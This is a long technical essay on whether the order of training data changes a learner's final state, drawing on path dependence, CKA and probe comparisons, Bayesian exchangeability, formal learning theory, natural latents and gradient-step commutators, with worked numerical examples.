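# Order-dependence of learned knowledge: whether the same lessons in a different order produce a different world-model

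## The question, and how agreement between learners is measured

A learner is order-dependent if its final state changes when the same data arrive in a different order. Teachers assume this is true of people and plan their courses around it. In artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, order-dependence could affect whether two capable systems trained on the same data form the same model of the world.

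Suppose two learners start out identical, but one gets lesson A and then lesson B, while the other gets B and then A. Do they end up knowing the same things? Cornuéjols (2006), in *Machine Learning*, asked this about a learner that receives just two pieces of data, and answered that in general the two orders can lead to different states. Knowledge here means the learner's world-model, or what it has internalised about how things are. Its internal activity and its predictions on new cases reveal this model.

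The question has a definite answer only if its terms are defined strictly. "Identical" learners have the same design, starting point and settings, and are subject to the same chance events. Experimenters can arrange that for a computer program but not for a person, so studies of people compare groups. "The same data" means the same examples, each shown the same number of times. "A different order" means that only the sequence changes, which is harder to arrange than it looks. Cornuéjols notes that a teacher can vary the choice of material, its order and the speed of presentation. Swapping two lessons can easily change the other two as well as the order. For instance, many training recipes take smaller steps as training goes on, so later examples each count for less.

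### Order and history

People often discuss the question under the name "path dependence", a term from economics and political science. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had become "a trendy way to say that history matters", and distinguished two kinds of dependence. Page calls a process path-dependent if the next outcome can depend on the order of past events, and "phat"-dependent (an anagram of "path") if it depends on which events occurred but not on their order. For example, jurors might announce their votes one after another. If each juror is swayed only by the number of guilty votes so far, the process is phat-dependent, but if it also matters to them who spoke first, it is path-dependent.

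Page's best example is an urn holding one maroon ball and one brown. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Over many draws the urn can settle at 80% maroon, or 63%, or any other share, so the outcome depends heavily on the history of draws. But it doesn't depend on their order, since three maroon draws and one brown always leave four maroon balls and two brown. If instead the first draw adds one ball, the second two, the third four, and so on, the same draws in a different order can produce a different urn. Drawing maroon then brown leaves two maroon balls and three brown, while drawing brown then maroon leaves three maroon and two brown.

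Researchers who work on neural networks mostly use "path dependence" more broadly than Page does, to mean that the final state depends on how training went, including starting weights, order, settings and chance. Order-dependence is one part of this and corresponds to Page's narrower sense. A network might depend heavily on its starting weights and hardly at all on order, so evidence of one kind of dependence is not evidence of the other.

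Page also distinguishes a history that affects the next outcome from one that affects the long run. If each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour, early draws still affect the next few, but the urn drifts back to an even mix. Order effects in training could likewise be clear halfway through and gone by the end.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers.

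The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, and the gradient says how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 0.5, so an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4 and the gradient is −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises to 0.58, the output rises to 1.16, and the error falls to about 3.4. This method, gradient descent, adjusts billions of weights at once in large networks.

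In practice each step uses a small group of examples, called a batch, and averages their gradients. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and the program usually shuffles the examples randomly before each one. A single number, the seed, usually fixes both the random starting weights and the shuffles, so two runs with different seeds differ in both. Comparing such runs gives some evidence about path dependence, but it can't separate the effect of order from the effect of starting weights.

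*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes training as a dynamical system, with the weights as its state and the training data as its environment. The order of the data can affect the result because each gradient is computed at the weights produced by earlier steps.

### Four levels of agreement

Two trained networks can agree in their weights, their representations, their answers on familiar inputs, and their answers on inputs unlike those in training. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define it for a set of inputs as a table of numbers from one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit.

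Weights are the strictest level at which to compare networks, and the least informative. For example, a network might have two hidden units, which sit between input and output. The first has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the second has 5 and 1. If f is the fixed function inside each unit, the output for input x is 3f(2x) + 1f(5x). Swapping the two units along with their connections gives 1f(5x) + 3f(2x), which is the same function with the weights in a different order. A layer of 128 units has more than 10²¹⁵ such rearrangements, so a large distance between two sets of weights may not reflect any difference in what the networks compute.

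Representations can vary more than this. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. Such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₁, which gives the hidden activity, and then by a second matrix W₂, which gives the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activity but leaves the product W₂W₁ the same, so the output doesn't change. The hidden activity can take nearly any form, and the paper includes a solution in which the hidden patterns for a set of items trace out an elephant. Networks with the same hidden activity can also produce different outputs.

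This result does not rule out comparing representations, because it shows which solutions exist, not which of them training will find. Braun and colleagues proved that, among the solutions with the smallest weights, the data fully determine how similar the network's internal representations of any two inputs are. They also found that these similarities can vary little among networks whose output must withstand random changes to the weights. If training favours solutions like these, two networks may well end up with similar representations, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

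Comparing answers can also mislead, because learners that agree on the tested inputs may differ elsewhere. The functions x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but at 2 they give 2 and 4. A learner trained only on 0 and 1 could have learned either function, and testing it on those inputs would not show which. Klabunde and colleagues note that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that inputs outside the training distribution tend to amplify differences. Those inputs are the informative ones for comparing world-models, because the training data do not determine the answers there.

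If two networks answer differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the networks differ only in the final step that turns activity into an answer. But we can't conclude anything about their representations from similar answers.

### CKA, probes and disagreement

The most common score for comparing representations is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought into the study of neural networks. Their idea was to avoid matching units one by one. Instead, ask of each network which inputs it treats as similar to which, and compare the two patterns of similarity. Let X and Y be the tables of activity from the two networks for the same inputs, with each column shifted so that its average is zero. The linear version is

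CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ turns a table on its side and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity patterns, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for a perfect match.

An example with three inputs and one unit per network shows how CKA works. Let the first network's activity be X = (−1, 0, 1) and the second's be Y = 2X = (−2, 0, 2). Then YᵀX is 4, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 8, so CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. Doubling every activity doesn't change CKA. If instead Y = (1, −2, 1), then YᵀX is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0.

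Each value of the second Y equals 3X² − 2, so anyone who knew X could work out Y exactly. Linear CKA is still zero because the relationship is not linear. A low score therefore shows that two representations are arranged differently, but they may still contain the same knowledge.

CKA does not change when units are reordered or when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to extend this to every invertible linear change, because the resulting score could not distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs. As a result, some harmless changes lower CKA. For example, suppose a network has two units with activities (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1) on three inputs, and a copy differs only in that the first unit's activity is ten times larger. The next layer can undo the change by dividing one weight by ten, yet CKA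 drops from 1 to about 0.34. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that even networks computing exactly the same function need not score high, for reasons that include unequal scaling and duplicated features. The standard estimate of CKA can also come out too high when there are few inputs, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

Other similarity scores, including some that compare each input's nearest neighbours, do not always agree. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found that popular measures often conflict even on whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. A single CKA value is therefore hard to interpret alone, but it becomes useful when compared with the value for a pair of networks that differ in some other known way.

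A linear probe is a narrower test, which checks whether a given piece of information is present in an easily usable form. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a simple classifier, which can only compute weighted sums, on the activity of one layer. If the classifier can identify the digit in a picture, that layer contains the digit's identity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. It shows differences that accuracy hides, since two models that are each right 90% of the time may disagree on anything from none of the inputs to a fifth of them.

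Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used all of these measures in an experiment close to the thought experiment. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both members of each pair from the same weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned 5–9 first, and both then had an identical final phase of training on all ten digits. After 10,000 steps of that phase, the two groups averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy. CKA, averaged over two layers, was about 0.85. The pairs disagreed on 2.7% of images, close to the 2.9% sum of their error rates, which suggests that the two networks mostly got different images wrong. Probes trained on 50 examples of each digit did 0.58 percentage points better on the networks that had begun with 0–4, but with 500 examples the gap shrank to 0.09 points. So both networks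 held much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently.

### Two confounds

Mutlu's experiment ends with a shared training phase to separate lasting effects of order from simple forgetting. A network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After learning A and then B, it may be good at B but have lost much of A, and the reverse order may do the opposite. This difference is order-dependence by definition, but it is shallow because the last thing taught dominates each network. One of Page's urns works similarly, since added balls disappear after a fixed number of draws and only the recent past affects the outcome. A deeper effect of order should survive further training on common material. In Mutlu's experiment, the internal difference did survive. Five pairs that continued to 50,000 shared steps showed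 no sign of converging, with an average CKA of about 0.81. However, these were small networks on an easy task, and they might still converge with longer training.

The other confound is that many experiments on order also change the data. A curriculum is a chosen order of training material, typically from easy to hard. But Stein and Raidl describe curriculum training as making some examples likelier than others at different stages. They cite a 2009 experiment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in which a network learned to classify shapes. The network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The timing of the switch affected how well it classified new shapes. But the timing also changes how many examples of each kind the network trains on, so the result cannot be attributed to order alone.

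A clean test uses exactly the same examples in each order. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of training language models to follow instructions, does this with pairs of data sources. Each pair is trained in both orders, with the same rows of data, number of steps and seed. The experiment also includes nine runs at a constant learning rate, so that the source that comes last does not get smaller updates.

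## Learners for which order cannot matter, and why real ones differ

Some learners provably end in the same state whatever the order of their data. The standard case is a Bayesian learner, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Its starting probabilities are its prior, and each observation changes them by multiplication:

new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood

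The likelihood is the chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and is used here because the learner rescales the results to add up to one. If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, each observation contributes one factor to a product, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product.

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and the learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each head multiplies the learner's belief in a given θ by θ, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. Heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads therefore both give θ²(1 − θ), which rescales to 12θ²(1 − θ), the Beta(3,2) distribution. Its mean is 3/5, so after either sequence the learner expects heads on the next flip with probability 60%. The two orders give different estimates after one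 flip and after two, because the learner has seen different data by then. In the first order the expected chance of heads goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and then 3/5, and in the second it goes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/2 and then 3/5.

A learner treats observations as exchangeable if it gives the same probability to every rearrangement of a sequence. The observations need not be independent. In Page's first urn, known as a Pólya urn, each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour, so drawing a red makes another red more likely. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black, the probability of red-red-black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of black-red-red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators are the number of balls in the urn at each draw, so they are 2, 3 and 4 whatever order the colours come in. The numerators are 1 for the first red, 2 for the second and 1 for the black, wherever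 those draws fall in the sequence.

### Where the guarantee stops

The order of events can be evidence. Suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or "sticky", meaning that each flip after the first has a 90% chance of repeating the previous result. A fair coin produces heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads with probability 0.125 each. A sticky coin produces the first with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The learner's belief that the coin is sticky therefore falls from 50% to 26% after the first sequence, or to 4% after the second.

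This learner is right to respond to order, since the two sequences are different evidence. But the order in which it hears about the flips doesn't matter, as long as it knows the order in which they happened. If someone reports the third flip first and says it was the third, the learner still ends at 26%.

Bayes' rule also assumes that the learner is sure of what it observed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases where it isn't, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. The glimpse sets the probability of some fact E, say that the cloth is green, to a new value q. The learner then adjusts its belief in any other claim H:

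new P(H) = q × P(H if E) + (1 − q) × P(H if not E)

Suppose one glimpse sets the probability of green to 0.8 and another sets it to 0.3. A learner who gets them in that order ends at 0.3, while the reverse order leads to 0.8. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes a similar case, in which the second piece of evidence overwrites the first, and credits the general result to Diaconis and Zabell (1982). *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) extends that result to a form of Jeffrey's rule that handles several pieces of evidence at once.

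A rival rule, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes order irrelevant again by multiplying the learner's odds by a factor for each glimpse. If the first glimpse favours green by 4 to 1 and the second counts against it by 7 to 3, a learner that began at even odds ends at odds of 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, a probability of about 63%, in either order. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting existing beliefs and Pearl's as factoring in evidence. It adds that Jeffrey's rule may be the better model of human thinking, because people are also sensitive to order.

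Jeffrey's learners may not receive the same data. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes evidence of 4 to 1, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 takes more than 9 to 1. A glimpse that leaves both learners at 0.8 must therefore have been more persuasive to the one who started at 0.3.

### Learners that keep one hypothesis

Memory is a more practical limit. The guarantee requires a learner to keep track of every hypothesis, and there can be far too many. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) point out in *Rational approximations to rational models* that just ten objects can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. They studied psychologist John Anderson's model of how people learn categories, in which a learner infers such a grouping from the objects' features. The order of the objects doesn't affect the full model's result, but to make the model workable, Anderson used a shortcut called the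 local MAP algorithm (for "maximum a posteriori", or most probable). It puts each new object wherever it most probably belongs, given the groups so far, and never moves it afterward.

The problem appears with as few as three objects, described by three yes-or-no features as 111, 110 and 100. Suppose that before its features are considered, a new object is as likely to start its own group as to join the group of any one earlier object. Within a group, each feature works like the coin with a uniform prior, so if the only member has a feature, the next member has it with probability 2/3.

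Suppose the objects arrive in the order 111, 110, 100. The second object matches the first on two features, so the probability of its features is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148 if it joins the first and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 if it starts a new group. The learner therefore groups it with the first. For the third object, the probability of its features is 3/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.094 if it joins this pair, which is doubled because the pair has two members. The result, 0.188, is higher than the 0.125 for a new group, so the third object joins as well and the learner ends with one group.

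If the order is instead 111, 100, 110, the second object matches the first on only one feature. Joining the first object's group scores 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.074, and starting a new group scores 0.125, so the second object starts a new group. The third object scores 0.148 for either existing group and 0.125 for a new one, so it joins one of the existing groups. This learner ends with two groups after seeing the same three objects. A full Bayesian learner would keep all five possible groupings and, in either order, would give the single group a probability of about 31%, the highest of the five, and the second learner's grouping about 21%. Anderson and a colleague, Michael Matessa, found the same weakness in a clustering experiment, where the algorithm always predicted one grouping for one type of order and a different grouping for the other.

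Sanborn and colleagues replaced the shortcut with a particle filter, which tracks several candidate groupings, or particles, at once. When an object arrives, the filter generates every way of adding it to each particle, then draws the next set of particles at random, favouring the more probable. In a toy problem, 100 particles gave a result nearly indistinguishable from the exact answer. A filter with one particle cannot undo its earlier choices, so a single run can end with a poor grouping, but the average over 10,000 runs came close to the exact answer. The one-particle filter also described human judgments well. On this account, order effects in people are a by-product of limited computation.

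How the learner uses its limited memory also matters. Abbott and Griffiths (2011), in *Exploring the influence of particle filter parameters on order effects*, simulated a task in which a plant mostly causes an allergic reaction in one block of trials and mostly prevents it in another. Over both blocks together, the plant makes no difference. A filter that reweighted its particles but never replaced them correctly estimated that the plant had no effect. Another filter replaced unlikely particles with copies of likely ones after every trial. Its final estimate matched the first block because it had already discarded the particles that would have fitted the second. A third filter replaced particles only when their weights became very uneven, then nudged them at random to restore variety. With 50 particles, its estimate followed the most recent trials. People's judgments can favor either the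 early or the recent trials, depending on how often the experimenter asks for a judgment.

Other models of human concept learning produce order effects because the learner stores concepts and builds later ones from them. Gradient descent carries forward a single setting of the weights, so it also lacks the Bayesian guarantee that order won't matter.

### What order-independence costs

Researchers in formal learning theory have worked out whether idealised learners with unlimited time can learn less if they must ignore order. In a model that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner receives all the members of a set of numbers one by one, in any order, and after each one guesses a program that lists the set. It succeeds if, for every possible order, it eventually settles permanently on a correct guess. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (Kötzing and Palenta, 2014) gives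 the example of a learner that guesses "multiples of 4" until it sees an even number that 4 does not divide, then switches to "multiples of 2".

Success in this sense already means that every order leads to a right answer. But many programs list the same set, and a learner could settle on different ones after different orders. An order-independent learner settles on the same program for a given set, whatever the order. Lenore and Manuel Blum showed in 1975 that if some learner can learn a collection of sets, an order-independent learner can too, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs list the same set. Mark Fulk showed in 1990 that the order-independent learner can also have several other useful properties.

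The proof uses what Kötzing and Palenta call locking sequences, which are finite sequences of a set's members after which the learner's guess is correct and no further members change it. Every successful learner has one for each set it learns. An order-independent learner can be built from it by putting all finite sequences in a fixed list. After each new number, the new learner finds the first sequence in the list that contains only numbers seen so far and whose guess hasn't been changed by any continuation tried so far. It then outputs what the original learner would guess after that sequence. This search eventually settles on the first locking sequence in the list, which depends on the set but not on the order in which its members arrived.

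The new learner needs only the set of numbers that have appeared and a count of the items received, not their order. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (Berger, Böther and colleagues, 2020) showed that this restriction is also harmless when the final guess must be a program that decides whether any given number belongs to the set. Learners without the count are much weaker, which *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (2020) attributes to a lack of "learning time". Once every member of a finite set has appeared, a learner that sees only the set receives the same input forever, so nothing in its input shows that it has had more time to compute.

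Learners that remember only their current guess are weaker still, as Berger and colleagues proved, and order can decide whether they learn at all. Khazraei, Kötzing and Seidel (2020), in *Learning Half-Spaces and other Concept Classes in the Limit with Iterative Learners*, consider labelled data, such as "5 is in the set, 8 is not". If the labels may come in any order, no such learner can learn both every finite set and the set of all numbers. Once the learner has settled on "all numbers", a new member such as 70 fits that guess, so the learner does not record it. If later labels show that the set is finite, the learner cannot tell that 70 belongs to it.

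If the labels come in counting order (0, 1, 2 and so on), the same kind of learner can learn this collection, and any other collection of sets for which a single program can test membership. Counting order makes up for the missing memory. A learner that has reached 100 can infer that it has already received the labels for 0 to 99, and it can work them out again from its current guess, because that guess fitted all of them.

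### Learners with different starting beliefs

Two exact Bayesian learners with the same prior agree after seeing the same exchangeable data, whatever the order. If their priors differ, they may still come to agree. Suppose one learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and another starts with a Beta(9,1) prior, which expects heads 90% of the time. After 600 heads and 400 tails, the first learner gives heads a probability of 60.0% and the second gives it 60.3%.

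David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962, known as the merging theorem. Let P and Q be two learners' probabilities for an endless stream of observations. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) states the theorem with two conditions. First, Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Second, both must be countably additive, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Then, with probability one under Q, the largest gap between the learners' probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as both see more of the same stream. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if absolute continuity holds in both directions, this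 also happens with probability one under P.

The theorem also applies when Q is the process that really generates the data, in which case P's forecasts become accurate. This holds if P is a mixture of hypotheses that gives the true process positive weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to the claim that all ravens are black. The learner's probability for the claim approaches its probability under the true process, even though the claim covers endless future observations.

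Both conditions matter. Pomatto and colleagues show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, and that without countable additivity, learners with compatible starting beliefs can disagree forever. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) lists the need for absolute continuity among the theorem's main limitations.

Even a very open-minded learner can fail the condition. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair, and another has a uniform prior over its chance of heads. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next flip will converge. But however much data they see, the first will remain certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half, and the second will give this probability zero, because a uniform prior gives any single value probability zero.

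The theorem is relevant to order because early lessons can act like a prior for later ones. If early lessons only shift a learner's probabilities, enough shared data can erase the difference between learners. If they remove hypotheses altogether, as happened in Abbott and Griffiths's filter that replaced particles after every trial, the theorem's condition can fail and the disagreement may last.

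### The same predictions from different concepts

Merging is agreement about observations, and two learners can agree about every observation but explain them differently. For example, a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives any particular sequence of *a* heads and *b* tails the probability *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!, and the urn gives any particular sequence of *a* reds and *b* blacks the same probability. A learner who sees only the results cannot tell whether they came from a coin with a fixed hidden bias or an urn whose contents change with every draw. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point in 1975 that different theories can imply the same observations.

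Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when two such learners must nevertheless have concepts that translate into each other. Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent, a hidden variable that explains why the observations are related. Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to be a mediator, which means that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For example, the coin's bias is a mediator between two batches of flips.

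Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, exactly when her latent is also redundant. A latent is redundant if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. They call a latent that is both a mediator and redundant a natural latent.

If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, they share that information. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it contains everything they share and therefore determines Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if each observation alone determines it. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

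The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with a uniform prior over its bias. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit would be complete uncertainty between two outcomes. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. The same bound holds for any other mediator, including the contents of the urn after its first 1,000 draws. So a learner who thinks in terms of urns and one who thinks in terms of biases can both recover whether heads or tails was more common.

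The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another example of a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate it precisely, and once the temperature is known, distant portions give almost no further information about each other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind will come to use natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that links the observations. This is an intuition they have not proved. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find it.

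Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, if each of the two batches of coin flips has only one flip, the flips are still related, because a head on the first makes a head on the second more likely. But neither flip determines anything about the other, so the only redundant latent is a constant, which cannot explain the relation. Even if Alice and Bob gave identical probabilities to both flips, Alice would have no guarantee that her latent was a function of Bob's.

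## Why gradient descent depends on order

Gradient descent lacks the Bayesian learner's guarantee of order-independence because each gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier examples have already changed. The same example can therefore change the weights differently depending on when it appears in training.

### Two steps in either order

Suppose a network starts with weights θ₀ and takes one gradient step on lesson A and one on lesson B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be their Hessians, or curvature matrices. A Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, so a small movement v changes B's gradient by about H_B v.

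The step on A moves the weights by −ηg_A. At the new weights, B's gradient is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B subtracts η times this, which gives

A then B: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The same argument with the letters swapped gives

B then A: θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are identical, so they drop out when we subtract one result from the other:

difference = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + smaller terms

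Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the smaller terms add up to at most a constant times η³ if the steps are small enough and the curvature changes smoothly. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets the commutator, or Lie bracket, of the two lessons' gradient steps. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, brought this basic tool of differential geometry into the study of neural network training.

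In a model with a single weight θ, for example, lesson A might have the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and lesson B the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The gradients are θ and θ − 1, and both losses have a curvature of 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, its gradient is zero, so the weight stays at 0 until B raises it to 0.1. If B comes first, it raises the weight to 0.1, where A's gradient is 0.1, so A then lowers it to 0.09. The formula gives a difference of 0.1² × (1 × 0 − 1 × (−1)) = 0.01. This is exact because the curvature is constant, which leaves no smaller terms.

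The bracket is zero if the two lessons use separate weights, because a step on one then doesn't change the other's gradient. Dherin points out that if the bracket is zero everywhere, following A's gradient continuously and then B's ends at the same weights as following B's and then A's. Dherin also expects the bracket to be small for two batches of the same kind of data, because their gradients tend to point the same way, and large when the data change sharply. This expectation is reasonable, but the bracket can be nonzero even when the gradients point the same way. In the one-weight example at θ = 2, both gradients are positive and the bracket is 1.

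Order can still matter when the learning rate η is small, despite the factor η², because a longer sequence contributes a term for every pair of steps, one on A and one on B. With k steps on each, there are k² pairs, so the gap is roughly η²k² times the bracket. A learning rate ten times smaller needs ten times as many steps to move the parameters as far, so the gap stays about the same.

The formula also becomes less accurate as the steps add up. With 20 steps on each lesson, the one-weight example ends at 0.88 for A then B and 0.11 for B then A. The gap is 0.77, but the formula predicts 4. It overestimates the gap because it assumes that the steps on each lesson stay as large as they were at the start. It still correctly predicts which order ends higher.

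### When further training removes the difference

Training on the same lessons in two different orders can produce different weights after one pass but the same weights after many. Suppose a learner has three weights, all starting at zero. Lesson A requires w₁ = 1, and lesson B requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. With squared-error loss, gradient descent on A changes only w₁, while gradient descent on B changes w₁ and w₂ equally.

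Fitting A fully first gives (1, 0, 0). The first two weights then sum to 1 less than B requires, so fitting B adds 0.5 to each and gives (1.5, 0.5, 0), and the learner has partly forgotten A. Fitting B first gives (1, 1, 0), which already satisfies A, so fitting A changes nothing.

Suppose the first learner repeats the lessons. A returns it to (1, 0.5, 0), and B takes it to (1.25, 0.75, 0). The next cycle ends at (1.125, 0.875, 0), and each further cycle halves the remaining error. Both learners therefore converge to (1, 1, 0).

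Each lesson always pushes the weights in the same direction, whatever their current values. In any order, the total change is some amount of lesson A's direction plus some amount of lesson B's, and only one such combination satisfies both lessons. Training that starts from the same weights and ends up satisfying both lessons therefore reaches the same final weights in either order. The same argument applies to any model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, as long as some setting of the weights fits all the data.

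The starting weights can still matter in such a model, which makes it path-dependent even without lasting order-dependence. Neither lesson changes w₃, so a learner that starts with w₃ = 5 ends at (1, 1, 5) in either order.

When lessons conflict, repeating them does not by itself remove the effect of order. In the one-weight example, the target is 0 in lesson A and 1 in lesson B. If training keeps alternating between them, the weight settles at 0.526 when each cycle ends with B and at 0.474 when each cycle ends with A. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks this gap from 0.053 to 0.005. Training recipes that lower the learning rate towards the end therefore reduce this kind of order effect.

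### When further training enlarges it

In a network with several layers, the direction in which a lesson pushes the weights depends on their current values, and the loss can have separate basins, each leading to its own solution. An example with a single weight, θ, is enough to show how order can matter. Let lesson A's loss be ¼(θ² − 1)² − θ and lesson B's be ¼(θ² − 1)² + θ. Their average is ¼(θ² − 1)², which has two equal minima, at −1 and +1, separated by a small hill that peaks at 0.

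The weight starts at 0, on top of the hill, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's gradient there is −1, so the step on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient at 0.1 is 0.901, so the step on B moves the weight back to 0.0099. By symmetry, training on B first and then A ends at −0.0099. The gap between the two results is 0.0198, close to the 0.02 that the formula predicts.

If both learners now train on the average loss, they start on opposite sides of the hill. At first, each step multiplies each learner's distance from the top by about 1.1, and the learners end at +1 and −1. More training of this kind won't bring them together, even though they have seen the same lessons.

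The hill also changes which lesson has more influence. In the earlier one-weight example, it was the last lesson. Here it is the first, since A favours positive weights and the learner that had A first ends up positive. The difference comes from the curvature. In a valley, the further the first lesson moves the weight, the harder the second pulls it back, whereas on a hilltop, the first lesson's push weakens the second's opposing pull.

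Order decides the outcome here only because the learner starts almost exactly on the dividing line. If it starts at 0.05, both orders keep it on the positive side and it ends at +1. With this learning rate, order matters only for starting points within about 0.008 of the dividing line. A small early difference can have a large effect, but only if the network is near a boundary between basins. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that this is most likely while a feature is still forming, since small changes can then determine what form it takes.

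Researchers can look for such boundaries by measuring the loss while moving gradually in a straight line from one trained network's weights to the other's. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) recommends this for networks trained in different orders. In the example, the loss rises from 0 to 0.25 halfway between the two solutions. In a large network, such a rise is weaker evidence of a boundary, because a curved route with low loss may still connect the two solutions.

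### Shuffled and fixed orders

With a fresh shuffle before every epoch, A comes before B in about half of the epochs and after it in the rest. The average of the two endpoints derived above is

θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + ½η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B)

The two orders end half a bracket from this point, on opposite sides. Over many epochs these displacements cancel only partly, because shuffling rarely produces each order exactly the same number of times.

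For the lessons with targets 0 and 1, it is easy to calculate the gap between a learner that always gets A then B and one that always gets B then A. Each epoch shrinks the existing gap to 81% of its size and adds 0.01, so the total is 0.01 + 0.0081 + 0.0066 and so on, which adds up to the 0.053 found above. If the order is instead random in each epoch, the weight scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.009, and two such runs typically end about 0.01 apart.

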